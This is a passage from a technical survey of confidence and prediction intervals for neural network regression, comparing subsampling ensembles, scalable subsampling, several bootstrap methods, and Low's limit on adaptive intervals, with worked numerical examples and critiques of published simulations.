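Each z is an input-output pair. T₁(z) is the change in the expected prediction at x when one training point is fixed at z. T₂ is the effect of a pair of points beyond their two separate effects, and later terms do the same for larger groups, up to all r points. The terms have mean zero and are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of a single network's prediction.

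Averaging over all subsets shrinks these variances at different speeds. The first-order terms keep r/n of the variance they contribute to a single network, the second-order terms about (r/n)², and the third-order terms about (r/n)³. If r is a small fraction of n, little remains except the first-order part,

(r/n) Σ T₁(zᵢ), summed over all n data points.

This is a sum of n independent terms, so the central limit theorem applies. Its variance is r²ξ/n, where ξ is the variance of T₁(z). ξ is also the covariance between the predictions of two networks whose training sets share exactly one point.

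Suppose the first-order and second-order terms each account for half of a single network's variance. The first-order term then accounts for 91% of the variance of the average when r = n/10, but only two thirds when r = n/2, where the argument for normality is much weaker.

### The Ensemble Subsampling Method

Meng and Li (2025), in *Inference for Deep Neural Network Estimators in Generalized Nonparametric Models*, build a confidence interval on this result. Their method also handles binary outcomes and counts. For these, the network estimates the log-odds of the outcome or the logarithm of the expected count, and the last step converts the ends of the interval back. With continuous outcomes and normal noise there is nothing to convert, and training minimises the ordinary squared error. The steps are:

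1. Choose a subsample size r = n^γ, with γ below 1, and draw B subsamples of that size without replacement. B should be at least of order n.
2. Train one network on each subsample.
3. Average the B predictions at x to get f̂_B(x).
4. Estimate the variance σ̂² of this average with the infinitesimal jackknife.
5. Report f̂_B(x) ± 1.96σ̂, converting the endpoints if necessary.

If the estimated log-odds are 0.5 and σ̂ is 0.31, the interval runs from −0.11 to 1.11, which corresponds to probabilities from 0.47 to 0.75.

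Unlike the ordinary jackknife, the infinitesimal jackknife needs no further training. It measures how the average would respond to a slight change in a point's weight. Let J_bi equal 1 if subsample b contains point i and 0 otherwise, and let J̄ᵢ be its average over the B subsamples. Define

Z_bi = (J_bi − J̄ᵢ)(f̂_b(x) − f̂_B(x)), and V̂ᵢ = the average of Z_bi over b.

V̂ᵢ is a covariance. It is positive if the networks that trained on point i tend to predict higher values at x than the networks that did not. The variance estimate is

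σ̂² = c Σᵢ V̂ᵢ² − [c / (B(B − 1))] Σᵢ Σ_b (Z_bi − V̂ᵢ)², with c = n(n − 1)/(n − r)².

The first part works because V̂ᵢ is approximately (r/n)(1 − r/n)T₁(zᵢ). Squaring V̂ᵢ, summing over the data and multiplying by c gives approximately r²ξ/n, the variance of the first-order part. Unlike ordinary subsampling intervals, this formula doesn't require knowing how fast the error shrinks with n.

The second part corrects for using only B networks. Each V̂ᵢ contains random error, and squaring turns that error into a positive contribution. The n contributions are each proportional to 1/B, so their total does not vanish when B is of order n. In one simulation with 700 data points and 1,400 networks, the standard error averaged 0.40 without the correction and 0.31 with it, matching the true standard deviation of 0.31. The correction also removes the error that random starting weights add to V̂ᵢ, so the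 formula does not magnify training variance as the ordinary jackknife does.

Under the assumptions below, Meng and Li prove that

(f̂_B(x) − f(x)) / √(r²ξ/n)

tends to a standard normal distribution for almost all inputs x as n grows. Here f is the true function on the scale that the network estimates, such as log-odds. They also prove that σ̂² divided by r²ξ/n tends to 1. The coverage of the interval therefore tends to 95%.

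### What the theorem assumes

The networks in the theorem use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero. The other assumptions fall into five groups.

| Assumption | In words | What a user can check |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth, compositional f | f is a chain of smooth functions, each of which may depend on only a few variables. The data points are independent, and the noise has no heavy tails. | Independence and noise tails, to some extent. Not smoothness. |
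| Sparse, bounded networks | All weights lie between −1 and 1, the output is bounded, and few weights differ from zero. | The weights and outputs. The permitted number of nonzero weights depends on the unknown smoothness. |
| Near-global optimisation | The training loss is, on average, close to the lowest that any network in the class could reach. | Nothing direct, since the lowest value is unknown. |
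| Non-degenerate first-order term | ξ does not shrink much faster than 1/r at any input. | The size of ξ for one data set, but not the rate at which it shrinks. |
| Small pointwise bias | The bias at x is at most a constant times the error of the best network in the class. | Nothing outside a simulation. |

Meng and Li's simulations fall outside the theorem's conditions because their networks do not satisfy the sparsity condition. Constants aside, the theorem requires fewer nonzero weights than training points. With ten inputs and hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, each network has 9,729 weights, while the subsamples contained at most 364 points. Meng and Li argue that weight decay, which penalises large weights, and dropout, which switches off random units during training, keep the networks approximately sparse. But neither sets weights exactly to zero, and both move the fit away from the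 training-loss minimum in the optimisation assumption. The lack of sparsity matters because subsampling can fail when a model has about as many parameters as data points.

### Convergence rates and the size of the subsamples

The theorem needs subsamples large enough to keep the bias down, and how large depends on the convergence rate of the networks, meaning the speed at which their error shrinks with more data. For sparse ReLU networks, the squared error averaged over inputs shrinks, apart from logarithmic factors, at least as fast as

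n^(−2m/(2m + t)),

where m is the smoothness of f, roughly the number of derivatives it has, and t is the number of variables it depends on. Johannes Schmidt-Hieber proved this in 2020 for ordinary regression, and Meng and Li extend it to binary outcomes and counts.

For a compositional function, the convergence rate depends only on the component that is hardest to estimate. One of their examples has 24 inputs but combines twice-differentiable functions of at most four variables each, so its rate is n^(−1/2). Without that structure, the rate for a twice-differentiable function of 24 variables would be n^(−1/7).

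The condition on the subsample size is

γ > 1 / (1 + 2m/(2m + t)).

For smoothness 2 in five dimensions, 2m/(2m + t) is 4/9, so γ must exceed 9/13, or about 0.69. With 10,000 data points, n^0.69 is a little under 600. For the compositional example with 24 inputs, γ must exceed 0.67, compared with 0.875 for a function without that structure. These conditions describe how the subsample size must grow with n, so they do not imply that 600 points are enough when n is 10,000. They also depend on m and t, which a user does not know, and this limits what any confidence interval for f(x) can guarantee.

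The normal approximation, however, requires r to become a small fraction of n. With γ = 0.9, r/n falls to one tenth only when n reaches ten billion.

### From average error to error at one input

It may seem that a proved convergence rate should be enough for an interval. Wu and Politis (2024), in *Scalable Subsampling Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, restate a bound that Farrell, Liang and Misra proved in 2021. For a fully connected ReLU network with suitable width and depth, with high probability,

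average over inputs of (f̂(x) − f(x))² ≤ C·[n^(−m/(m + d)) log⁸ n + (log log n)/n],

where d is the number of inputs and C is an unspecified constant. Wu and Politis reduce log⁸ n to log⁶ n. For m = 2, d = 5 and n = 10,000, the expression in square brackets is about 3.7 million in the original bound and about 44,000 in the improved one. Such bounds describe how quickly error shrinks in very large samples. They are useless as the width of an interval.

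Even a much sharper bound would not determine the error at a particular input. An average squared error of 0.01 could mean an error of 0.1 everywhere, or an error of 1 at 1% of inputs and none elsewhere. This is why Meng and Li's theorem applies to "almost all" inputs. Part of their proof controls the bias through the average error, which leaves an exceptional set of inputs where the bias may be too large. The probability of this set tends to zero, but nobody can tell which inputs belong to it, and it can change with n.

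A bound on squared error also limits only the sum of squared bias and variance. By Hoeffding's decomposition, the variance of the first-order part of the ensemble average is at most r/n times that of a single network, while the bias stays the same. The squared bias has to be small compared with this reduced variance, which a bound on the total error of single networks cannot guarantee.

Meng and Li's assumptions partly conflict. Their proof needs ξ to stay above a multiple of r^(−(1 + ε)), with ε below about 0.11 when γ = 0.9, so a single network's variance can shrink no faster than about r^(−0.11). Yet for smoothness 2 in five dimensions, their convergence rate makes the average variance shrink at least as fast as r^(−0.44), up to logarithmic factors. The assumptions can hold together only if the networks are larger than the rate theorem allows, so that their variance falls more slowly.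 Meng and Li's separate result on bias does use larger networks, along with the assumption in the last row of the table. This is undersmoothing, which means choosing a more flexible fit than is best for accuracy so that variance outweighs bias. The strategy is sensible, but they largely assume that the bias at each input is small.

### Simulated coverage

Meng and Li's main simulations use ten inputs, only three of which affect the outcome, with n = 400 or 700 and B = 1,400. They fixed 80 test points and repeated the experiment 300 times for both a logistic model of binary outcomes and a Poisson model of counts. Coverage of the nominal 95% intervals, averaged over the test points, ranged from 88.6% to 94.6%.

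The figure was lowest where the bias was largest, in the Poisson model with 400 data points and the smallest subsamples. The table gives that model's results, with bias and standard deviations on the logarithmic scale.

| Points per subsample | Average bias | True standard deviation | Estimated standard error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 121 (γ = 0.8) | −0.32 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 88.6% |
| 163 (γ = 0.85) | −0.23 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 91.9% |
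| 220 (γ = 0.9) | −0.14 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 94.3% |

The variance formula gave nearly correct standard errors in every row. If the bias were −0.32 at every input, the normal calculation in the first section would give coverage of about 86%, close to the observed value. The best results came from subsamples of more than half the data, where the theoretical case for normality is weakest.

Harder problems lowered the coverage further. With 20 inputs, 17 of them irrelevant, coverage in the Poisson model fell to 77.1% for n = 400 and γ = 0.8. It recovered to 94.3% with n = 2,000 and γ = 0.9. In another test, Meng and Li used 700 data points and networks with four hidden layers of 30 units. Poisson coverage was 72.9% at γ = 0.8. The estimated standard error matched the true standard deviation at 0.34, but the average bias was −0.47. Larger subsamples raised coverage in the Poisson model, but for binary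 outcomes it stayed at about 82% regardless of subsample size. Extra depth increased bias here, whereas Arie and Gorfine needed a deep network to reduce bias in their most complex setting, so adding layers does not reliably reduce it.

Subsampling produced shorter intervals than other methods. For binary outcomes with n = 700 and γ = 0.9, its intervals had an average length of 0.26 and 92.9% coverage. Deep ensembles had an average length of 0.41 and 96.8% coverage, and an ordinary bootstrap gave almost identical results to deep ensembles. Subsampling's intervals were shorter partly because its predictions varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.31 compared with 0.47 for deep ensembles.

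Meng and Li also estimated the probability of readmission for 2,632 intensive-care patients. With ten inputs, the network intervals were about half as wide on average as random forest intervals (0.12 against 0.23), but with 46 inputs they were about twice as wide (0.31 against 0.16). Coverage cannot be compared on these data because the true probabilities are unknown.

### Scalable subsampling

Training thousands of networks is impractical on very large data sets. Scalable subsampling, which Dimitris Politis proposed in 2021, replaces random subsamples with consecutive blocks of data. Wu and Politis use blocks of size n^β and train one network on each. With n = 200,000 data points and β = 0.7, this gives 38 non-overlapping blocks of about 5,137 points. The estimate f̄(x) is the average of the 38 networks' predictions at x.

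Networks trained on separate blocks are independent, so the variance of f̄(x), including training variance, is 1/38 of the variance of one block's network. This result does not require the theory of U-statistics. Each data point is used in one training run, compared with about 730 in Meng and Li's simulations with n = 700 and γ = 0.9.

In a test with 10,000 points and a nonlinear f, training all the block networks took 353 seconds, while training one larger network of the same depth on all the data took 561 seconds. Their average estimated f at new inputs with a squared error of 0.031, compared with 0.045 for the best single network. For a linear f, the average did worse than the best single network, with a squared error of 0.102 compared with 0.048.

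The bias of f̄(x) equals the bias of a network trained on one block. Wu and Politis assume that a network's bias shrinks at every input at least as fast as n^(−Λ/2), with Λ greater than m/(m + d), so the squared bias must shrink faster than the bound on total squared error. They know of no theory that derives a network's bias from its width and depth, so the assumption concerns training as well as f.

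Given Λ, β is set to 1/(1 + Λ − m/(m + d)). For smoothness m = 2, d = 5 inputs and Λ = 0.5, this gives β = 0.82. The squared error then shrinks like n^(−0.41), compared with n^(−0.29) for a single network, ignoring logarithmic factors.

This β is better suited to point estimates than to confidence intervals. It makes the squared bias and the bound on the variance shrink at the same rate, so the bias need not become small relative to the standard error. Wu and Politis state that this choice makes the bias negligible, but their condition for that is β > 1/(1 + Λ − 2α) when a network's variance shrinks like n^(−2α). This β meets the condition only if the variance shrinks more slowly than the bound on total error allows. A confidence interval needs a larger β, which means fewer and larger blocks.

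Wu and Politis also propose estimating the bias by training networks on two much smaller block sizes and averaging the gap between their predictions and f̄(x) for each size. Suppose the gap is 0.40 for blocks of 125 points and 0.20 for blocks of 500. The bias then halves each time the block size quadruples, and extrapolating to 5,137 points gives a bias of about 0.06. The method can detect only bias that shrinks as the sample grows, because any bias that the networks share at every sample size cancels from the gaps.

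### Widening the intervals

The basic 95% confidence interval is f̄(x) ± 1.96s/√q, where q is the number of blocks and s is the standard deviation of the block predictions. It covered f(x) too rarely in the simulations, and Wu and Politis try two ways of widening it.

One method adds a multiple of (f̄(x) − y)² to the estimated variance, where y is an observed outcome at x. The multiple depends on the unknown rate α, so the method was tested with the largest and smallest plausible values. It is hard to recommend because a user who wants an interval at a new input has no outcome there, and even where one exists, the interval's width depends on the noise in that single outcome.

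The other method, iterated subsampling, divides each block of 5,137 points into 12 smaller blocks of about 396 and trains a network on each, so that the 12 networks form a small ensemble. It then scales down the deviations of the 38 small ensembles from f̄(x) to approximate the deviation of f̄(x) from f(x). The small ensembles have more bias than the main one, so this method can account for bias as well as variance. The scaling again depends on α, and Wu and Politis choose values that err towards wide intervals.

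The simulations used 200,000 data points and noise with a standard deviation of 1, and each was repeated 500 times. The linear function was the sum of ten inputs, and the nonlinear one was x₁² + sin(x₂ + x₃). The table shows the range of coverage over ten fixed test inputs at a nominal level of 95%, with the average interval length in brackets.

| Interval | Linear f | Nonlinear f |
|---|---|---|
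| Basic | 61–95% (0.37) | 73–93% (0.21) |
| Widened with an observed outcome, smallest multiple | 62–96% (0.38) | 82–93% (0.22) |
| Widened with an observed outcome, largest multiple | 88–100% (0.62) | 93–100% (0.51) |
| Iterated subsampling | 93–100% (1.42) | 97–100% (1.00) |

For the linear function, the basic intervals covered f(x) 89% of the time on average over the ten inputs, but only 61% of the time at one of them. Estimating s from 38 networks would by itself lower coverage only to about 94%, so bias must explain most of the shortfall. If the estimated standard error at that input was right, a bias of about 0.09 would be enough to lower coverage to 61%. That bias is less than a tenth of the standard deviation of the noise, but it is large relative to the standard error of about 0.05.

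Wu and Politis prefer the largest version of the outcome-based interval for its combination of coverage and length. However, this version does not always widen the interval most where basic coverage is lowest. For the linear function, the average length rose from 0.37 to 1.28 at an input where basic coverage was already 94%, but only from 0.29 to 0.30 at an input where it was 84%. Iterated subsampling is the better-founded choice, although its intervals were four to five times as long as the basic ones.

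### Prediction intervals and pertinence

Wu and Politis construct a prediction interval for a new observation by adding the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the residuals to f̄(x). They prove that its coverage tends to 95% at each input, provided the noise has the same distribution everywhere. In simulations with 10,000 data points, coverage at individual inputs ranged from 90% to 95%.

The interval does not account for error in f̄(x). This omission does not affect coverage asymptotically, because the estimation error vanishes while the noise remains, but it can lower coverage in a finite sample. In the house-price example, the noise-only interval covered about 94% of new prices, but it would cover only 88% if the network's standard error were 30 instead of 10. Politis calls a prediction interval pertinent if it captures the estimation error as well as the noise. An asymptotically valid interval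 need not be pertinent, and Wu and Politis did not build a pertinent one in the 2024 paper because of the computation it would take.

Wu and Politis (2025), in *Calibration Prediction Interval for Non-parametric Regression and Neural Networks*, try to compensate for estimation error without subsampling. They place a grid of values (200 in the simulations) over the range of the outcomes. For each grid value, they train a network to estimate the probability that the outcome at x is no greater than that value, and they then adjust the estimates so that they never decrease along the grid. The interval runs from the largest grid value whose estimated probability is at most 2.5% to the smallest whose estimated probability is at least 97.5%. Rounding outwards to the grid makes the interval slightly wider, by an amount that depends on the grid spacing and not on any measurement of how much the networks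 vary.

Wu and Politis prove that the coverage of these intervals is asymptotically at least the nominal level at every input. They also prove a finite-sample guarantee for a version that moves each endpoint one more grid step outwards. This guarantee requires training to find the best network in the class for every grid value, and grid steps wider than the remaining approximation error. The requirement on training assumes away sampling error, the main obstacle to finite-sample coverage, and Wu and Politis concede that this requirement may not be achievable in practice.

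The simulations are more encouraging. For the same nonlinear function with normal noise, the version that Wu and Politis recommend had average coverage between 95% and 97% with 2,000 data points, depending on the width of the networks. A simpler interval, which uses two networks to estimate the mean and variance and then assumes normality, covered 89% to 92%. With 10,000 data points, the recommended version covered 95% and the simpler interval 91% to 92%. The simpler intervals were slightly longer on average than the ideal length of 3.92, so their low coverage came from errors in position or width at particular inputs.

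## Theorems for bootstrapped networks

In the subsampling theorems, each network trains on a small part of the data. A bootstrap refit usually uses as many data points as the original fit, so its theory has to show that refits vary around the fitted network in the same way that the fitted network varies around the truth. The oldest results prove this for networks whose size stays fixed while the data set grows.

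### Small networks of fixed size

A network of fixed size is an ordinary nonlinear regression model f(x; θ), where θ is the list of weights. White (1989), in *Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, reviewed network training from this statistical point of view. In a separate paper that year, White studied networks with one hidden layer, trained by back-propagation, which adjusts the weights after each example. White proved that the weights, unless they diverge, converge to a value θ₀ that locally minimises the expected squared error, and that their error is asymptotically normal. Back-propagation turned out to be less efficient than least squares on the whole data set, but a second estimation step removes the difference. For least squares, the limit is

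√n(θ̂ − θ₀) → N(0, H⁻¹VH⁻¹).

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the expected loss at θ₀, and V is the covariance matrix of the loss gradient for one data point. A linear approximation turns this into a standard error for the prediction at x. If the noise has constant variance and the network can represent f, the result is the classical formula that Rivals and Personnaz use.

Franke and Neumann (2000), in *Bootstrapping Neural Networks*, proved that the bootstrap is consistent for the distribution of the fitted weights. It is therefore also consistent for smooth functions of the weights, such as a prediction. The resulting interval is for f(x; θ₀), the prediction of the best network of that size, which equals f(x) only if the network is large enough to represent f.

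Shin, Cho and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Bootstrapper*, describe the regularity conditions behind this consistency result as strong. Theory of this kind needs a single θ₀, an invertible H, and training that reaches the same minimum in every refit. Networks can violate each of these requirements:

- Suppose two hidden units have output weights of 3 and 1, and half of the refits return the units in swapped order. The first output weight then has a bootstrap standard deviation of 1, although all the refits make identical predictions. Putting the units in a standard order solves this problem.
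- Suppose f needs three hidden units and the network has four. The fourth unit can have an output weight of zero, and its input weights then have no effect on the loss. H has no inverse, and the normal limit fails. Reordering the units does not help.
- Refits from new random weights may end in different local minima, while the theorem describes only variation around one minimum.

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Asymptotic Properties of Neural Network Sieve Estimators*, study the fitted function rather than the weights because the weights are not identifiable. They let the number of hidden units grow with the sample size n, an approach called sieve estimation.

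Another way to avoid local minima is to draw the hidden weights at random, keep them fixed and fit only the output weights. This is a linear problem, and with a small penalty on the weights it has exactly one solution. *Statistical Inference with Ill-Conditioned Random Weight Neural Network Sieves* (2026) compares three bootstrap methods for such networks. All three worked fairly well for a simple function. For a function with a sharp peak, the coverage of the ReLU networks' intervals sometimes fell below 50% near the peak, while networks with the smoother tanh activation did better. The low coverage is probably due to bias at the peak, since a problem with only one solution has no local minima for the fit to get stuck in.

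### A residual bootstrap for ReLU networks

Madrid Padilla, Madrid Padilla and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Interval Construction and Conditional Variance Estimation with Dense ReLU Networks*, take a different approach. They put an upper bound on the network's error instead of estimating its distribution, so they need neither a normal approximation nor a bias that is small relative to the standard error. Their networks are dense, meaning that no weights have to be zero. The method splits the data into four quarters and works as follows:

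1. Train a network f̂ on the first quarter by least squares.
2. Compute the residuals y − f̂(x) on the second quarter. Train another network ĝ on their squares, so that ĝ(x) estimates the noise variance at x.
3. Divide each residual by √ĝ(x), then shift and rescale the results to have mean 0 and variance 1.
4. At the inputs of the third quarter, create new outcomes f̂(x) + √ĝ(x)·ε̃, where ε̃ is a randomly drawn standardised residual. Train a new mean network and a new variance network on them. Repeat this B + M times.
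5. Compute the mean squared error of each of the first B mean networks on the real outcomes in the fourth quarter.
6. Average the predictions of the other M mean networks at x. This average is the centre of the interval.

Step 3 lets the method handle uneven noise, which an ordinary residual bootstrap cannot do. This step depends on a good variance network, and using squared residuals helps provide one. In a simulation with two inputs and 2,000 data points, ĝ had a mean squared error of 0.005, compared with 0.160 for estimating the average of y² with a network and subtracting f̂².

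With α for one minus the nominal level, the half-width of the interval is

2√(a / (αM)) + b,

where

a = |Q + A²√(32[log(8/α) + log M]/n) + A√(8[log(64/α) + log M]/n) − v̄ + a₀|.

Q is the 1 − α/(4M) quantile of the errors from step 5. A is a bound on the size of the outcomes, v̄ is the average noise variance that one of the refitted variance networks predicts on the fourth quarter, and a₀ allows for the error in v̄.

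Held-out squared error consists of the noise variance plus the network's squared error in estimating f. Subtracting v̄ from Q therefore estimates how far a refit is from f, and the terms with A allow for sampling error. With the data held fixed, the M refits are independent, so averaging them divides their separate variation by M. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, then gives the first part of the half-width. The term b must cover the error that all the refits share.

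### Why more refits cannot shrink the interval to a point

Take n = 20,000 and α = 0.05, with outcomes between −1 and 1, so that A = 1. Let M = 1,000 and suppose that Q exceeds v̄ by 0.010. The two sampling terms are 0.138 and 0.075, so a is about 0.223, and the first part of the half-width is

2√(0.223 / (0.05 × 1,000)) = 0.134.

Madrid Padilla and colleagues give two versions of a₀ and b. The simpler one sets a₀ = α/(100 log² n), which is 0.000005 here, and b = 1/(100 log² n), which is 0.0001. The interval is then the average prediction ± 0.134.

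With M = 100,000 and everything else unchanged, the half-width would be only 0.0145, but the typical error of a single refit would still be about 0.1, the square root of 0.010. Averaging the refits cannot remove whatever error they all inherit from f̂ through the simulated outcomes.

The condition that prevents this collapse is the requirement on b. If e is the root-mean-square error of one refit in estimating f, the theorem sets

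b = 32e / (5α(1 − 0.58α)),

which is about 132e for a 95% interval. This does not depend on M. With e = 0.1 it gives b = 13, but outcomes between −1 and 1 already imply that f lies in that range, so the interval is valid and useless.

The simpler version replaces this b with 0.0001, which the proof permits only when e is below about 0.0000008. Even if a refit's error were as small as 1/√n, meeting this condition would take about 200 trillion data points. The constants in such proofs are loose, so the interval may cover well at much smaller n, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

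Adding refits to the average also makes Q harder to estimate. The theorem assumes that Bα²/M goes to infinity, but its proof uses the stronger condition that Bα²/M² goes to infinity. For M = 1,000 and α = 0.05, the inequality in the proof requires B to exceed two trillion. Madrid Padilla and colleagues used B = 1,500 in their simulations. With B this small, the quantile that defines Q is the largest of the 1,500 errors.

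The theorem guarantees only average coverage, since its probability is over the data and a randomly drawn input. Likewise, e and a both measure squared error averaged over inputs. Coverage at a particular x could be far below the nominal level. Madrid Padilla and colleagues leave intervals that hold simultaneously at all inputs to future work.

The coverage statement does not require a smooth f or successful training, because a badly trained network has a large e and therefore a wide interval. To prove that the interval shrinks as n grows, Madrid Padilla and colleagues assume that f and the noise variance are compositions of smooth functions, and that training finds the best network of a size that depends on their smoothness.

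A user does not know e, so the other version of the interval estimates it from the difference between held-out error and v̄. This is difficult because the multiplier is large. With normal noise of variance 1 and 5,000 held-out points, the difference has a standard error of 0.02 even if the network is perfect. Multiplying the square root of 0.02, which is 0.14, by 132 gives a half-width of about 19.

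### NeuBoots and the comparison with the pairs bootstrap

NeuBoots, the method from *Neural Bootstrapper*, was one of the competitors in the simulations. It replaces many training runs with one. It starts from a variant of the pairs bootstrap that gives every data point a random positive weight in the loss instead of drawing points with replacement, so no point drops out. For many statistical models, the two versions have the same large-sample properties.

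NeuBoots divides the data into blocks, one for each unit in the last hidden layer, and gives each block a random weight. In the loss, this weight multiplies the errors on the block's data points. It also multiplies the output of the corresponding hidden unit. NeuBoots draws new block weights in every pass through the data, so a single network learns how its predictions should change with them. After training, it imitates a refit by drawing new block weights and recomputing only the last layer.

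Shin and colleagues tested NeuBoots on a regression function with a single input, using three hidden layers of 500 units. Coverage of its 95% intervals was close to 95% at each input, similar to a bootstrap with 1,000 separately trained networks. Coverage with Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units at prediction time, sometimes fell below 70%. NeuBoots approximates the pairs bootstrap, so it can be valid only where the pairs bootstrap is. It also trains from only one random start, so the spread of its predictions doesn't directly measure the variation between starts.

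Madrid Padilla and colleagues compared the methods on five simulated functions with two to ten inputs, using 20,000, 50,000 and 100,000 data points. They generated 100 data sets for each of these 15 settings and checked the intervals at 100 new inputs per data set. NeuBoots used 2,500 draws of weights, and every other method used 2,500 refits. The table shows the range of average coverage across the settings.

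| Method | Nominal 90% | Nominal 95% | Nominal 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid Padilla and colleagues, b = 1/(100 log² n) | 90–92% | 95–96% | 99–100% |
| Percentiles of the residual-bootstrap refits | 33–53% | 13–39% | 15–45% |
| Pairs bootstrap, percentiles | 77–97% | 53–96% | 45–97% |
| NeuBoots | 78–89% | 50–95% | 46–98% |

NeuBoots approximates the pairs bootstrap and, as expected, usually had similar coverage. The new interval did much better than both, which Madrid Padilla and colleagues attribute to its explicit allowance for bias. That explanation does not fit the version in the table, whose b is about 0.0001. Nearly all of its width comes from the first part of the formula, where the largest term grows with A. In the simulations, A was the largest observed outcome, so a single outlier twice as large as the rest could nearly double the width of every interval.

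The results are also inconsistent with each other. For the third function with 20,000 data points, the coverage of the pairs bootstrap fell from 89% to 54% to 45% as the nominal level rose from 90% to 95% to 99%. The average length also fell, from 0.29 to 0.24 of the range of f. Neither can happen if the intervals are percentiles of the same refits, because the middle 99% always contains the middle 90%. Something other than the nominal level must have differed between the runs.

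The lengths reported for the new intervals do not closely match their formula either. Lowering α from 0.05 to 0.01 should make the intervals at least 2.2 times as long, since α appears under the square root and a can only increase. The reported lengths grew by factors of 1.2 to 2.2, with a factor below 1.7 in 13 of the 15 settings. Until someone reruns the comparison, it is weak evidence against the pairs bootstrap and NeuBoots.

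### Deep Bootstrap

A residual bootstrap assumes that the noise distribution has the same shape at every input after adjusting for variance. *Deep Bootstrap* (Chang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption by learning the whole distribution of outcomes at each input. It uses a conditional diffusion model, a network that simulates an outcome for a given input by starting with random noise and removing it in many small steps.

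The estimate f̂(x) is the average of n outcomes that the fitted diffusion model generates at x. For each bootstrap refit, this model generates one new outcome at every original input, and a new diffusion model trains on these outcomes. The refit estimate f̂\*(x) is the average of n outcomes that the new model generates at x. The 95% interval runs from f̂(x) minus the 97.5% quantile of f̂\*(x) − f̂(x) to f̂(x) minus the 2.5% quantile. Unlike a percentile interval, it shifts to correct for bias if the refits reproduce that bias.

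Chang and colleagues prove how fast the learned distribution approaches the true one. They measure the gap by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the outcome is one number and its density has smoothness β, the average distance over inputs shrinks at least as fast as

n^(−β/(d + 1 + 2β)),

apart from logarithmic factors, where d is the number of inputs. No method can achieve a better power of n over the same class of densities. The proof requires bounded outcomes, a density that stays away from zero over their range, and training that minimises the loss.

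They also prove that the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of f̂\*(x) − f̂(x) and f̂(x) − f(x) shrinks at this rate. This distance is roughly how far probability must move on average to turn one distribution into the other. The result further assumes that the learned distribution is itself smooth enough to serve as the target for the refits.

### Why closeness is not enough

Such a result implies very little about coverage, despite its resemblance to the consistency condition from the first section. Both errors shrink to zero as n grows, so their distributions approach each other whatever their shapes. If every bootstrap refit returned f̂(x) exactly, the distance between the bootstrap error distribution and the true one would be the average size of f̂(x) − f(x), which goes to zero for any consistent estimate. Yet the interval would have zero width and would practically never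 contain f(x).

A less extreme bootstrap might give a standard error of 0.5/√n, half the true value of 1/√n. Suppose the estimation error and its bootstrap counterpart are both normal with mean zero.

| Data points | True standard error | Bootstrap standard error | Distance | Distance × √n | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.4 | 67% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 | 0.4 | 67% |

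The distance falls by a factor of ten, but coverage doesn't improve. This is because the distance stays at 0.4 if we multiply both errors by √n before comparing them.

Chang and colleagues acknowledge this and add the missing condition as an assumption. For some sequence aₙ that shrinks to zero, the rescaled error (f̂(x) − f(x))/aₙ and the rescaled bootstrap error (f̂\*(x) − f̂(x))/aₙ must approach the same fixed distribution, one not concentrated at a single point. If this holds at x, along with a mild condition on the quantiles, the coverage at x tends to the nominal level.

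This coverage is pointwise, unlike that of Madrid Padilla and colleagues, but the theorem assumes most of what one would want to prove. The result on the learned distribution is too weak to justify those assumptions. With five inputs and β = 2, its rate is n^(−0.2), or about 0.1 for the 122,500 training points in one of the simulations. The intervals in that simulation extended only about 0.06 on each side, so even without its constant and logarithmic factors, the bound is larger than the error the bootstrap has to reproduce.

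Other recent work also assumes this step. According to Chang and colleagues, Wang and Politis (2026) obtain pertinent prediction intervals, which also capture estimation error, by assuming that the estimation errors in the original and bootstrap worlds have matching normal limits and negligible bias. *Prediction Inference of Time Series with Standard ReLU Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends such intervals to forecasts and notes that no direct result gives the asymptotic distribution of a deep network's estimate when the data are dependent.

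Deep Bootstrap reports simulations on five functions of five or ten input variables, with roughly 100,000 to 200,000 training points and 200 refits. The 95% intervals contained f(x) at 93.8% to 94.8% of 2,500 test inputs. But these are the percentages of inputs covered by a fitted model, and they don't reliably estimate coverage over repeated data sets.

In the simulations, the refits' mean squared distance from the original estimate was between 1.3 and 4 times the estimate's own mean squared distance from f. The two would be about equal if the bootstrap had the right scale. A likely reason for the difference is that the bootstrap counts training variance twice, a problem Arie and Gorfine corrected in their bootstrap.

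The procedure also takes a lot of computation. With 122,500 training points and 2,500 test inputs, following it literally means generating about 62 billion outcomes, each requiring many network evaluations.

### The limit on adaptive intervals

Better proofs could remove some of these assumptions, but not all of them. In 1997, Mark Low proved a limit that applies to every method, including neural networks. Suppose a confidence interval for a function's value at a point must keep its coverage for every function in a broad class. For many standard classes, its average length must then be of about the same order when the true function is very smooth as when it is among the roughest in the class.

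A simple case shows why. Take a million equally spaced inputs between 0 and 1 and normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the interval for f(0.5) must have 95% coverage for every function whose slope is never steeper than 10. Compare two such functions:

- f₀ is zero everywhere.
- f₁ is zero except for a tent-shaped peak at 0.5, with a height of h = 0.025 and sides of slope 10.

The peak is so small and narrow that the data barely reveal it. The sum of its squared heights over all the inputs is

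(2/3) × 1,000,000 × h³/10 ≈ 1.

With noise of variance 1, the probability of any event therefore differs by at most 0.38 between the two functions. Under f₁, the interval must contain 0.025 with probability at least 0.95, so under f₀ it must contain 0.025 with probability at least 0.95 − 0.38 = 0.57. Under f₀ it must also contain zero with probability at least 0.95, so it contains both values with probability at least 0.52. An interval that contains both is at least 0.025 long, so the average length under f₀ is at least 0.013.

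Someone who knew f was constant could use an interval of length 0.0039. An interval valid for all slopes up to 10 must be more than three times as long on average, even when f is constant. This ratio grows with more data, because the first interval's length shrinks like n^(−1/2) and the second's minimum length shrinks only like n^(−1/3).

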